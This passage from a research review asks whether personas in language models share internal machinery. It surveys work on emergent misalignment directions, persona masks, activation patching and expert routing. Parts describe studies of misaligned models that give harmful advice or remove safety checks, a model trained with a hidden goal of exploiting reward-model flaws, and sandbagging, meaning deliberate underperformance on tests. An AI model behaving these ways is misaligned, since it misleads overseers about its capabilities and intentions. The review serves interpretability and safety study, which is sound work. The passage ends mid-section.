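Soligo and colleagues (2025) looked for a common direction by comparing a misaligned model's harmful and harmless replies, much as researchers do to make a persona vector. According to Wang and colleagues, adding this direction to the original model made it misaligned, and removing it from several misaligned models made them more aligned. Nadaf compared three versions of Qwen2.5-14B, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. Their activations had shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes.

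Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found much less agreement in Qwen2.5-32B. Activations vary more in some directions than in others, which can make unrelated directions look alike, so they corrected for this. After the correction, the directions for insecure code and bad medical advice had a similarity of 0.27, and the other five pairs had 0.12 or less. The similarity between financial advice and extreme sports fell from 0.57 to 0.04. In the medical model, removing its own direction cut misaligned answers from 21% to 10%, but removing the code model's direction didn't reduce them.

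The harmful characters also behave differently from one another. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour and found that models with similar overall rates could differ greatly in how often they showed each kind. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that some fine-tunes produce harmful answers while describing themselves as aligned. A group of related traits, combined differently by each dataset, would explain these results better than a single harmful character. That would fit the proposal that networks assemble characters from common parts.

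Narrow training doesn't always activate a harmful character. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced the effect of insecure code in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both training runs. In Nadaf's own fine-tunes, insecure code produced misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, but the same code presented as teaching material produced them 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, so the original contrast between the two did not reappear. These failures to replicate matter more for predicting when training will go wrong than for deciding whether characters and abilities share machinery, which requires only some clear cases where a small change brings out a harmful character.

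### How much a small change can contain

Turner and colleagues (2025) produced some of the smallest changes. According to Wang and colleagues, they went down to a "rank-1 adapter" on a single weight matrix. If W is the original matrix and x is its input, the adapter changes the output to:

*Wx + b(a · x)*

Here a and b are lists of numbers that training adjusts. The adapter measures how far the input points in direction a, then adds that amount of direction b. This is much like steering with a strength that varies from token to token. For a matrix with 5,120 rows and columns, a and b together contain 10,240 numbers. The matrix contains 26 million, and a model of that width may have 14 billion parameters.

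An adapter this small can't contain new methods for writing software, recalling chemistry and planning a crime, so if the harmful character can do these things, it must rely on weights that were there before. The argument is even stronger for steering, which doesn't change any weights. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that adding a vector made Qwen3.5-27B broadly misaligned, but that adding it at layers 24 and 25 had almost no effect. This suggests that the model's own layers have to process the vector before it can lead to harmful words.

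Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, in which the model received only a score for each answer. A model could hardly learn a new way to reason about gaining power from scores for bad health advice.

Drake and Eberstadt found that training Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code produced fewer misaligned answers when training could adjust more weights. The rate fell from 10.4% with rank-1 adapters throughout the model to 1.3% with rank-64 adapters, and to about 0.3% when training could change every weight. If the harmful character needed new machinery, more adjustable weights should have made it easier to produce. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training with few adjustable weights uses an existing persona, while training with more can build a dedicated circuit for insecure code. This pattern may be unusual, because two smaller Qwen models had low rates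 at every rank, and training on bad medical advice made about 22% of the 32B model's answers misaligned even when every weight could change.

Most misaligned models come from larger changes than Turner's. Vetter and colleagues, for example, put rank-32 adapters on all the attention and feed-forward matrices. The argument from size applies to these models only if they work through the same kind of switch. They seem to do so only in part. Removing the relevant directions from an already misaligned model eliminated 36% of the misalignment in Nadaf's experiment and about half in Drake and Eberstadt's. The rest may have come from other changes.

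### What the switch may be connected to

Even if a single feature can switch on misaligned behaviour, the harmful character may not share the Assistant's machinery. Pre-training could have given villains their own machinery for some skills, and a single feature could activate it. The harmful character would then be using weights learned in pre-training, as the argument requires, but different ones from the Assistant's. The experiments described here would give the same results whether or not the two shared machinery.

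Villainous characters are unlikely to have separate machinery for skills such as algebra, because the model would have had few examples to learn it from. Texts that strongly activate the harmful features include offensive jokes, descriptions of villains and cynical opinion pieces, which rarely contain algebra. Separate machinery is more plausible for manipulation, which villains in fiction often practise.

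A misaligned model also seems to keep at least some of the Assistant's representations. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) took an honesty vector from Llama 3.3 70B and added it to a version of the model made misaligned by training on risky financial advice. Misaligned answers fell from 41% to between 21% and 24%, and the score on an honesty test rose from 46% to at least 75%. So the misaligned version still responded to the original model's honesty vector. But honesty is a trait, so this doesn't show that the two characters share a skill.

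*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers another explanation, that harmful training damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct. It proposes training a model on harmful data while preserving how it answers questionnaires as other characters. If the Assistant still became harmful, that would show a switch can work without this damage. In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), a misaligned Qwen model's knowledge scores stayed within about one point of the original model's. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), knowledge scores barely changed after training on malicious characters. These results are some evidence against more general damage, but, as in the steering experiments, such scores can miss a lot of it.

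The tests used to find these switches reveal little about skill. Most consist of short questions, and another model grades the answers for malice. When asked for quick ways to make money, one misaligned GPT-4o answered "Rob a bank" and "Start a Ponzi scheme", which takes no special ability. The scoring may also make harmful characters look more capable than they are, because Wang and colleagues replaced incoherent answers with new samples, and other researchers didn't count such answers as misaligned.

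A feature that makes a model malicious doesn't necessarily make it good at carrying out a long plan. The character would have to keep track of its goal over many steps, hide what it was doing and recover from mistakes. In Wang and colleagues' closest test of this, a model could remove safety checks while pursuing another objective, such as making software more efficient. Turning up the toxic persona feature increased this sabotage, but the test measured whether the model would remove the checks, not how well it could plan. Some reasoning models trained to give bad answers also mentioned a "bad boy persona" while working out a reply. So a harmful character can be present during reasoning, but this doesn't show that it reasons as well as the Assistant.

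## Whether separate subnetworks for characters can be cut out of a model

We can find a switch that turns on a harmful character without learning which weights the character then uses. Ye and colleagues looked for the separate persona subnetworks that the owned view suggests. They deleted most of a model's weights, kept those that seemed most important for one persona, and checked whether that persona emerged.

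### Choosing which weights to keep

The method starts with 128 sentences that fit the persona. Ye and colleagues' program runs them through the model and records the average size of each input to each layer. It then scores every weight in the attention and feed-forward layers:

*score = size of the weight × average size of its input on the persona's text*

For each output of a layer, the program keeps the weights with the highest scores and sets the rest to zero, without any training. Researchers call the list of weights to keep a mask, and the remaining weights are the subnetwork. The scoring rule is based on Wanda, a model-shrinking method from *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023).

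Suppose an output has four weights and the mask keeps two:

| Weight | Average input, introvert text | Score | Average input, extravert text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.1 |

The introvert mask keeps the first and fourth weights, and the extravert mask keeps the first and second. Both keep the first because it is large. The persona's text affects only half of the formula, so any two masks should keep many of the same weights.

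Ye and colleagues also tried a version called "Sparse", which takes account of how much each input varies.

### Masks compared with prompts and fine-tuning

One test asked models to choose between an answer that fits a persona and one that doesn't. These are the results for Llama-2-13B:

| Method | Power-seeking | Wealth-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 41.0% | 44.0% |
| Prompt with retrieved examples of the persona | 45.5% | 50.5% |
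| Mask (Wanda) | 51.5% | 54.5% |
| Mask (Sparse) | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| Best mask forced away from its opposite | 56.5% | 66.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 64.0% | 71.0% |

The masks beat both kinds of prompt but not fine-tuning. Guessing would score 50%, so prompting was a weak baseline. All the scores are multiples of 0.5, so the test probably had 200 questions, which would give a standard error of about 3.5 points. On that estimate, the best power-seeking mask scored less than two standard errors above guessing, although the wealth-seeking result is clearer.

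On a role-playing test, the model chose the right line for characters from *Friends* 42% of the time with the best mask and 18% of the time with prompting. However, the reported prompting scores for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B are identical to two decimal places on all five scripts, so one set is probably a mistake.

The masks could also change a model's Myers-Briggs type, a four-letter code for introversion or extraversion (I/E), intuition or sensing (N/S), feeling or thinking (F/T), and judging or perceiving (J/P). In the best setting, this worked 75% of the time, which would be 12 of the 16 types. Some failures involved types that differ by one letter, such as INFJ and INFP.

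### How much the masks overlap

Ye and colleagues report that the masks for opposite Myers-Briggs traits in Llama-2-13B differ by an average of 1.34% for I/E, 1.08% for F/T, 0.76% for J/P and 0.75% for N/S. The largest difference for any one kind of layer is 1.44%, for I/E in the feed-forward blocks. They don't define the measure precisely, but it is probably the share of all weights that one mask keeps and the other deletes. Another table gives the sparsity (the share of weights deleted) as 60%, so each mask kept 40%.

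If two masks each keep a random fraction d of the weights, they disagree on 2d(1 − d) of them, which is 48% when d = 0.4. The introvert and extravert masks differ on only about 1%, so the two characters use almost the same subnetwork.

The figures for another pair of personas look very different. For power-seeking and wealth-seeking, the researchers report the Jaccard overlap (weights in both masks divided by weights in either). It was 0.40 with Wanda and 0.24 with Sparse. For random masks, the expected value is:

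*d² / (2d − d²) = d / (2 − d)*

This equals 0.25 when d = 0.4. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) gives the same formula in terms of sparsity.

The two measures can be converted into each other. If two masks each keep a fraction d of the weights and disagree on a fraction x of all the weights, their Jaccard overlap is (2d − x)/(2d + x). For introversion and extraversion, the overlap is (0.8 − 0.0134)/(0.8 + 0.0134), or about 0.97. Other plausible definitions of the difference also give an overlap above 0.93.

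The choice of measure doesn't explain the conflict. At 60% sparsity, a Jaccard overlap of 0.40 would mean that the masks disagree on about 34% of the weights, roughly 25 times the figure for introverts and extraverts. Ye and colleagues chose power-seeking and wealth-seeking as an example of similar personas, so the masks for that pair should disagree less than those for introverts and extraverts.

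The subject of the text may explain part of the difference. Questions about power and questions about money activate different inputs whoever is answering, while the Myers-Briggs examples may cover similar subjects for every type. The sparsity could also differ, since the researchers don't state it for the Jaccard figures. At 80% sparsity, both overlaps would be well above the chance level of 0.11. At 60%, the Sparse figure of 0.24 would be slightly below chance, which would be strange for two masks that both favour large weights. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers calculated it.

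To know whether masks differ meaningfully between personas, researchers also need to compare masks made from different samples of the same persona's text. Ye and colleagues don't report this comparison, and they ran every experiment with a single random seed. *SelectInfer* (2026) made a similar comparison for tasks, using the 40% most active neurons. The overlap was 59% to 70% between batches of prompts from the same task, and 24% to 26% between different tasks. Some of the 1% difference between opposite Myers-Briggs types could be sampling noise. But some of it is probably real, because the traits with the larger differences, I/E and F/T, were also the ones the masks changed more reliably.

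### Masks forced apart

The contrastive version of the method is designed for pairs of opposite personas, such as power-seeking and power-rejecting. Its Wanda variant replaces the average input in the score with the difference between the two personas' average inputs, divided by how much those inputs vary. A weight scores highly only if it is large and its input distinguishes the two personas.

After choosing weights for the power-seeking mask, the method excludes them from the power-rejecting mask. The two masks would share no weights even if the intact model used the same machinery for both personas, so the lack of overlap is not evidence that the model separates them.

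The contrastive masks for power-seeking and wealth-seeking still overlapped by 0.16 to 0.18, so the program can't have applied this exclusion fully to that pair. The scoring rule alone would tend to reduce their overlap, because it ignores inputs that are equally active for a persona and its opposite.

A model may have more weights than it needs to write fluent English, so two masks with no weights in common could each select enough of them. Fluent writing from both wouldn't show that each persona has its own machinery for English, and the same goes for algebra. The intact model has all of its weights available whichever persona it plays.

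### Restoring one layer at a time

Ye and colleagues also looked for the layers that mattered most. Llama-3-8B normally answers a Myers-Briggs questionnaire as an ENFJ, but with the INFP mask it answered as an INFP. They then restored the deleted weights in one matrix at a time.

Restoring a feed-forward matrix in layer 3 cut "perceiving" answers from 15 to 6 out of 19, and "feeling" answers from 17 to 11 out of 20. Restoring an attention matrix in the first layer changed no score by more than two answers. Ye and colleagues conclude that the test identifies where the model implements the INFP persona.

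The test shows that deleting certain weights helped to produce the INFP answers, because restoring them pushed the model back towards its usual personality. But those weights are outside the INFP subnetwork. The test never removes the weights inside it, so it can't show whether the INFP persona needs them or whether other personas could do without them.

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) gives an example of stronger evidence. Removing the parts of a model that encode one fact for one task lowered performance on that fact in that task by 10% to 93%. Performance on the same fact in other tasks, and on other facts in the same task, changed by at most 2%. So a model can store the same fact separately for different tasks, which makes separate storage for different characters more plausible. Ye and colleagues' experiments don't include a similar test for personas.

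### Whether a masked persona keeps its skills

Ye and colleagues tested the Myers-Briggs masks on two general benchmarks, using Llama-3-8B. On MMLU, accuracy fell from 37.8% to 36.9% with Wanda and 36.2% with Sparse. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, it fell from 67.5% to 66.8% with Wanda and 65.3% with Sparse. Ye and colleagues describe the losses as no more than 1.6%, although the largest is 2.2 points.

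The starting MMLU score of 37.8% is suspiciously low. Llama-3-8B usually gets around 65%, so there may have been a problem with the prompts or the scoring. Guessing gives 25%, so the starting score was only 12.8 points above chance. The masks removed 0.9 and 1.6 of those points, or about 7% and 13%.

Ye and colleagues don't give the sparsity for their benchmark results, but the small losses are also surprising if the masks deleted 60% of the weights, as in the main Myers-Briggs experiment. Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, used Wanda with ordinary web text to delete 60% of the weights of a similar model, Llama-3.1-8B. The model kept 81% of its performance on multiple-choice tests of common sense, but only 12% on mathematics and 1% on code, so an INFP subnetwork that keeps its MMLU score might still be unable to write a program. Kurz,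 Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Language-Specific Calibration for Pruning Multilingual Large Language Models*, found that even at 50% sparsity, Wanda lowered Llama-3-8B's score on open-ended questions in English from 38.3 to 19.4.

The text used to make a mask also affects which skills survive. Xu and colleagues found that a model pruned with another method, SparseGPT, kept 0.4% of its coding performance when they used web text and 52% when they used a mixture that included code and mathematics. An introvert mask made from conversations about feelings could therefore lose algebra just because the conversations contained none. To compare two characters' algebra fairly, researchers would need text in which both characters solve the same problems.

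### Learned masks

In *Persona-Pruner*, Kim, Tack and colleagues (2026) used training to choose the masks. For each of ten personas, such as a 44-year-old financial analyst, they selected instructions that seemed especially relevant and had a larger model rewrite the answers in the persona's voice. They froze the smaller model's weights and trained only the masks, which determine which feed-forward units to keep. The prompt still described the persona.

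When Kim and colleagues removed 25% of these units from Llama-3.2-3B, it scored 81 out of 100 for role-playing, compared with 83 for the intact model. The best general-purpose pruning method they tested scored 48. A single mask trained on all ten personas did worse than separate masks for each persona. Personas with similar descriptions tended to have similar masks (correlation 0.65). Kim and colleagues conclude that different personas reside in different subnetworks.

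Their evidence that the masks are stable is weaker than it looks. They measured the overlap between every pair of personas, repeated the training with another random seed, and found a correlation of 0.99 between the two sets of overlaps. This shows that the same pairs were relatively similar each time, but not how large the overlaps were or whether one persona got the same mask twice. Because each mask keeps 75% of the units, even random masks would have a Jaccard overlap of 0.6.

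The masks could also differ because of subject matter, since the analyst's text included questions about the stock market. *Double-Scoring* (2026) reports the same pattern without characters, with masks for two related medical tasks overlapping more than masks for less similar tasks.

A task also usually has more than one mask that works. *Task-Aware Spectral Pruning* (2026) made small changes to its masks and found 10 to 18 different ones for the same task that performed almost equally well, with Jaccard overlaps of 0.78 to 0.84. The masks for reasoning and coding overlapped by 0.78, the low end of the range for a single task. A weight that appears in one persona's mask but not in another's may therefore be replaceable for both.

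Choosing a mask by training can also teach a model something new. *Specialist Mediators* (2026) cites work that found strong subnetworks for particular tasks in networks with random weights. Those weights stored nothing about the tasks, so the skill must have come from the choice of mask. Something similar may have happened when Kim and colleagues removed a quarter of the feed-forward units from Qwen2.5-3B and its role-playing score rose from 46 to 81. This objection applies less to Ye and colleagues' masks, which they calculated from activations without training.

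A mask can also preserve a character much better than it preserves the model's skills. Kim and colleagues removed half of the feed-forward units from Llama-3.1-8B, then briefly retrained the remaining network on the persona's text. The score on their own role-playing test fell only from 87 to 82. Accuracy on PIQA, a two-option test of physical common sense, fell from 81% to 65%, a loss of about half the model's advantage over guessing. So a subnetwork can keep a character's voice while losing some of what the intact model can do in that voice.

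### Adding a personality to the weights

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, changed weights instead of deleting them. They fine-tuned a model on 10,000 conversations that expressed one end of a Big Five trait, then subtracted the original weights to isolate the change. They could add this change to a model at any strength α:

*new weights = old weights + α × (fine-tuned weights − original weights)*

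Varying α, the strength of the change to a trait, moved Llama-3.1-8B's agreeableness score between 1.1 and 4.9 on a five-point scale, while its performance on an instruction-following test stayed stable. Combining changes for all five traits lowered performance once their strengths added up to more than 2.

The changes also transferred to a Korean version of the model, a version that could interpret images, and one trained to play characters such as Beethoven. This suggests that a personality can be largely independent of a model's skills even when both depend on the same weight matrices. But following instructions is a limited test of skill. Each combination was also a new model, so the experiment doesn't show how two characters share one set of weights.

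In *DPN-LE*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found, as Chen and colleagues did, that changing "personality" neurons damages a model, and they tested how much of the damage is avoidable. When they used an earlier method to change about 20,000 neurons for each trait in Llama-3-8B, its accuracy on school mathematics fell by 5 to 66 points from a starting 75%.

Zheng and colleagues then changed only about 700 neurons, chosen because their activity differed most between the two ends of a trait. The average trait rating was almost as high, at 9.1 out of 10 instead of 9.4. The average loss in mathematics fell from 16 to 10 points when they increased a trait, and from 41 to 5 points when they reduced one. Much of the original damage therefore came from changing neurons that weren't needed for the trait. The remaining losses, which reached 19 points for high neuroticism, could mean that some neurons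 are used for both personality and mathematics, or that even a small change disturbs the model's calculations.

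## Whether reasoning and planning use the same parts under different characters

Deleting or changing a model's weights shows which ones a character doesn't need. To learn which parts of the model the character uses on a particular question, researchers have to trace the computation as the model answers.

### Good students and bad students

In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) changed one word in a prompt and looked for the parts of the model that responded to the change. They told Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, what kind of student it was, then gave it about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The 16 kinds of student were described by four racial identities, four colours, four words of praise such as "good" and four insults such as "dumb". Poonia and Jain repeated the main experiments on two other small models.

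The insults made almost no difference. On average, they lowered the probability of the correct answer by 0.0027 compared with the words of praise, or about a quarter of a percentage point. These are the results for one pair:

| | "Bad" student right | "Bad" student wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" student right | 6,834 | 272 |
| "Good" student wrong | 245 | 6,691 |

The good student got only 27 more questions right, a margin that chance could easily produce.

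Exactly one of the two students was right on only 517 questions. Each was right about half the time, so if their mistakes were independent, that number would have been about 7,000. This fits shared machinery better than separate circuits, but it doesn't rule out separate circuits, because they would make many of the same mistakes if they learned from the same text. The result also shows no sign of a gate that holds back the bad student.

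However, the model had to reply with a single letter, so it may hardly have played the student. Its answers as the "dumb" and "bad" students differed on 492 questions, almost as many as its answers as the "good" and "bad" students did. Most of these differences were probably on questions where the model was nearly undecided and any change of wording could change its answer.

Poonia and Jain used activation patching to find where the label had its effect. For questions that one student got right and the other got wrong, they copied the output of one part of the model at a time from the successful student's run into the other's. If this raised the score of the correct answer relative to the average of the four options, that part carried some of the difference between the students.

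The largest effects came from the feed-forward blocks in the first few layers and the attention heads in the middle layers. In the first feed-forward block, copying the output at the label's token worked almost as well as copying it at every token. The early blocks had no direct effect on the answer, so their influence must have passed through later layers. Poonia and Jain conclude that the early blocks turn the label into a richer description of the student, which the middle attention heads then pick up.

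Izawa and colleagues also found that attention brings in the persona. While each model wrote its reply, the persona vector settled into its final direction just after one attention layer (layer 20 of 28 in their Qwen model and layer 14 of 32 in their Llama model).

These experiments locate where information about the persona enters, but not where the model computes the answer. Both students saw the same question, so patching between them would miss any part that worked the same way for both. The information about the student could adjust a shared calculation, close a gate, or switch the model to separate machinery.

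Poonia and Jain also suggest that racial labels introduce a bias that hampers reasoning, because copying activations from a neutral "helpful assistant" improved the answers of the Asian and White students. But they selected questions that the assistant got right and the student got wrong, so the copying could only help. For the Asian student, there were 262 such questions, and another 227 that the student got right and the assistant got wrong.

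### A plan traced through a couplet

Lindsey and colleagues traced a simple plan in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the first line of a couplet, which ended with "grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the sound of "grab it" activated features for words that rhyme with it. Those features activated others for two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then helped produce "like", which led up to the comparison, and finally "rabbit" itself.

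When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time. Steering these features changed the ending only when it was done at the line break. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so the model may not always plan, or their method may miss some plans.

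In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) separate two parts of planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a future word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that lead up to the future word. They found both over very short distances in Qwen3-14B. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the model activated features for "accountant", which made it write "an" instead of "a". In couplets, Qwen models often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom planned far ahead.

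A model can also represent a plan without using it. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that simple classifiers could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break in the largest Gemma, Qwen and Llama models they tested. They then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. Gemma 3 27B switched to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time. The replacement had almost no effect on the other models, because they kept taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line. Ma and Rui report that *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) had found the same in most open models of up to 30 billion parameters.

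So different models can use different parts for the same task, and two characters in one model might too. None of these studies changed which character was writing the poem. No published study appears to have traced the same circuit, for planning or anything else, under two characters.

### The same sum inside and outside a conversation

The closest thing to such a comparison is a sum that Lindsey and colleagues traced twice, once as the bare text "calc: 36+59=" and once as a question to the Assistant. They found the same features active both times. One path estimated the size of the answer, another worked out that it ended in 5, and together they gave 95. The bare text doesn't involve the Assistant, so the Assistant seems to use an arithmetic circuit that isn't specific to it. This supports the hypothesis that characters share machinery, but it is only one sum and involves no second character.

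The researchers then asked the Assistant how it had found the answer. It said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. People learn this method at school, but the network had used a different one. A pirate and a professor could likewise describe different methods while using the same circuit.

The surrounding text can also change how a model approaches a problem. As one step in a longer problem, Claude 3.5 Haiku needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly. Without a hint, it apparently guessed. When the user suggested that the final answer was 4, the model worked backwards from that answer and gave the cosine as 0.8, because its next step was to multiply by 5. The weights were the same in both cases, but the context determined which steps ran. The researchers couldn't see why the model used the hint. A character could perhaps have a similar effect, with one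 that flatters the user being more likely to work backwards from the user's answer.

Training can tie a goal to one character. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model with a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its replies. One feature representing those flaws was active in all 100 short conversations with the Assistant that they tested. When they removed the conversation format but kept the same text, it was active in only one. Suppressing this and related features reduced the probability that the model would add an unrequested rhyme to a poem, a habit the goal had produced, from about 48% to 12%. Although this experiment concerned a goal rather than a skill, it shows that a computation can depend heavily on whether the Assistant is speaking.

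### Traits that rise and fall during reasoning

A model may write many paragraphs of reasoning before it answers, and its active persona may change along the way. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) tracked this in four open models, using persona vectors for eight roles, including an interpreter who restates the problem, a planner, a solver and an arbiter who commits to an answer. The paper measured how far the activations pointed along each vector at every token. On average, the interpreter was strongest at the start and the arbiter at the end.

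These roles are stages of problem-solving that any competent character might go through, so they are quite unlike characters such as a pirate or a villain. They may not be distinct stages inside the model, since the eight vectors covered only about two to four independent directions. Measurements along these vectors helped predict whether an answer would be correct, but only about as well as measurements along eight random directions.

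Herrmann and colleagues also strengthened or weakened particular roles in particular paragraphs. Accuracy rose by 0.8, 2.2 and 4.4 percentage points in three models and fell by 14.5 in the fourth. Each model answered 504 questions, so the smallest gain was four questions and the loss was 73. The loss is too large to be chance, but the researchers haven't yet determined whether the steering disrupted the reasoning or only made the text less fluent. These results don't favour one hypothesis about characters over another.

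The method could be more informative with real characters. When Qwen3.5-4B played a kindergartener and solved an algebra problem, it was unclear whether the model had stopped playing the child to do the algebra. Researchers could make a vector for the kindergartener and track it through the reasoning. If the child's traits faded during the algebra and returned for the reply, that would suggest the model had switched characters. If they stayed strong, the model could evidently do algebra while playing the child.

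### What a character says and how it plays

In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) tested whether trait vectors change a model's decisions as well as its words. They steered Qwen2.5-7B while it played simple economic games. In one, the model received $100 and chose how much to give another player, who had no say. Adding an altruism vector raised the average gift from $15 to as much as $55. The model also talked more about kindness and less about "utility" when explaining its choices.

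Steering the model with a forgiveness vector could move its words and decisions in opposite directions. In another game, the model decided how much money to entrust to a partner who had previously returned nothing. As Sun and Zhang strengthened the vector, a second model rated the replies as more forgiving, but the steered model entrusted less money. It wrote about rebuilding confidence and often sent around $30 as a cautious first step.

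This could be a sensible plan for a forgiving but careful character. Or the vector may have changed the tone of the replies more than the reasoning behind the decision, which would fit Izawa and colleagues' finding of attention heads that mainly affect style. Either way, ratings of how a character sounds are a poor predictor of what it will do.

The altruism results are what we would expect if, as the shared view holds, one decision process served characters with different goals. But they are weak evidence for that view, because these games don't measure skill well. Giving away $55 is reasonable for an altruist but bad for an egoist. Strong steering away from altruism made the model give away more money, even in the game where generosity brings no benefit. This looks like a selfish character pursuing its goal badly, but it may be the result of general damage, since replies also become less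 coherent at extreme settings. A better test would give two characters the same goal in a game that requires several steps of calculation.

### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test. A sandbagging model isn't necessarily playing a character, but like a model playing a kindergartener, it has a skill and the context calls for a poor result. The simplest way to produce that result would be to work out the answer as usual and replace it at the last step.

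In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) found changes that a simple veto wouldn't explain well. They gave four models, with 20 to 70 billion parameters, a prompt to answer correctly or an incentive to answer wrongly, without changing the weights. They then measured which attention heads' outputs varied together from question to question. When the models underperformed, heads that normally work as a group were less connected in all 16 comparisons, which covered four models and four ways of grouping the heads. Disabling some of the affected heads recovered part of the lost accuracy.

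This fits a gate inside the network better than suppression of the answer at the very end. However, the averages cover all layers, so they don't show whether the reorganisation comes before or after the model has worked out the answer. Niyigaba and colleagues also say they haven't established a causal link between these networks and sandbagging. Their control was a paraphrase of the honest prompt, which is a much smaller change than adding an incentive to fail.

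The scores suggest that some models did work out the answer. Llama 3.3 70B scored 6.5% on difficult science questions when it was underperforming, far below the 25% expected from guessing. To avoid the correct answer that reliably, it must usually have identified it. At least in this model, the gate seems to act after much of the reasoning is complete.

Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, propose a more specific sequence in which early layers write a signal that the model should underperform, and a later layer reads it and selects an answer. They tested this in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that they had instructed or trained to underperform. Resetting the signal at a single layer restored the lost capability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%.

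That is close to what the gated hypothesis predicts, since the model scores badly and then recovers without new training. But the same intervention failed at every layer in models whose training had changed their internal state across many layers. Those models still had the skill, and a different intervention restored their performance. So if intervening at one layer doesn't restore a skill, the character may still have access to the machinery behind it.

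### Tracing one plan under two characters

The most useful missing experiment would follow the same piece of reasoning under two characters who are both good at it. Couplets in Gemma 3 27B would be a convenient place to start, because Ma and Rui have already found where that model holds the rhyme. Researchers could ask the Assistant and a pirate to complete couplets with different rhymes, then copy the activations at the line break from the Assistant's poem into the pirate's. If the pirate's line took on the Assistant's rhyme but still sounded like a pirate, both characters would be using the plan in the same way. Lindsey and colleagues used a similar swap to show that languages share circuits.

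Ma and Rui found that five attention heads in Gemma carry most of the information about the rhyme to the line break. The next step would be to disable those heads while each character writes, to see whether the pirate's rhymes and the Assistant's depend on the same ones.

Tracing a circuit for each character and counting the parts they share would be less informative. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that the overlap depends on the size of the parts counted. In Gemma 2 models, circuits for different tasks can have a Jaccard overlap of 0.62 to 1.00 when researchers count whole components, such as attention heads. The overlap is at most 0.19 for nearly all pairs of tasks when they count single neurons. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared the connections between parts and found average overlaps of only 0.30 to 0.66 even between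 variants of one task. As with persona masks, an overlap of 0.5 between the pirate's circuit and the Assistant's would mean little without the overlap between circuits from two samples of the Assistant's own poems.

Two characters could also use the same connection at different points in the text. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that circuit-finding methods can miss this, because they include or exclude each connection for all tokens at once.

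To test for gating, researchers could repeat the experiment with a character who is supposed to be bad at rhyming, such as a young child. They would first check whether the rhyme was present at the line break when the child failed to use it, then copy in the Assistant's activations. If the child began to rhyme, the machinery for carrying out the plan must already have been available to that character.

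## Whether mixture-of-experts models give characters separate experts

In most networks, researchers have to intervene to find out which parts a character uses. In a mixture-of-experts model, they can record which blocks of weights processed each token. If characters use separate machinery in any kind of model, it should be easiest to see in this one.

### How the router works

The parallel blocks, or experts, take the place of the usual feed-forward block in a layer. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, describe the usual steps in routing a token. The router multiplies a token's current state x by a matrix, which gives every expert a score. The k experts with the highest scores run, and the layer adds up their outputs:

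*output = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + gₖEₖ(x)*

Here E₁(x) is the output of the first selected expert and g₁ is its share of the total, which grows with its score. If k is 2 and the top scores are 2 and 1, the first expert's share is e²/(e² + e¹) = 0.73 and the second's is 0.27. Some models, such as DeepSeek-V2-Lite, also have shared experts, which run for every token.

Many of the studies below use Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 48 layers. Each layer has 128 experts, 8 of which run for each token. The model has 30.5 billion weights but uses 3.3 billion per token. These figures imply that the experts hold about 29 billion weights and the rest of the model about 1.5 billion.

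That remainder includes the attention layers, which use the same weights for every token. Experts, like other feed-forward blocks, process one token at a time, so different tokens can easily use different experts. Attention compares tokens, which is simplest when the same weights process all of them. So even if a pirate character and the Assistant never used the same expert, they would still share nearly half of the weights active on any token.

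### Load balancing

Without some correction, training tends to send most tokens to a few experts and leave the others undertrained. Developers therefore often add a penalty for uneven use. In one common version, N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of selections that go to expert i, pᵢ is the average probability the router gives that expert, and λ sets the strength:

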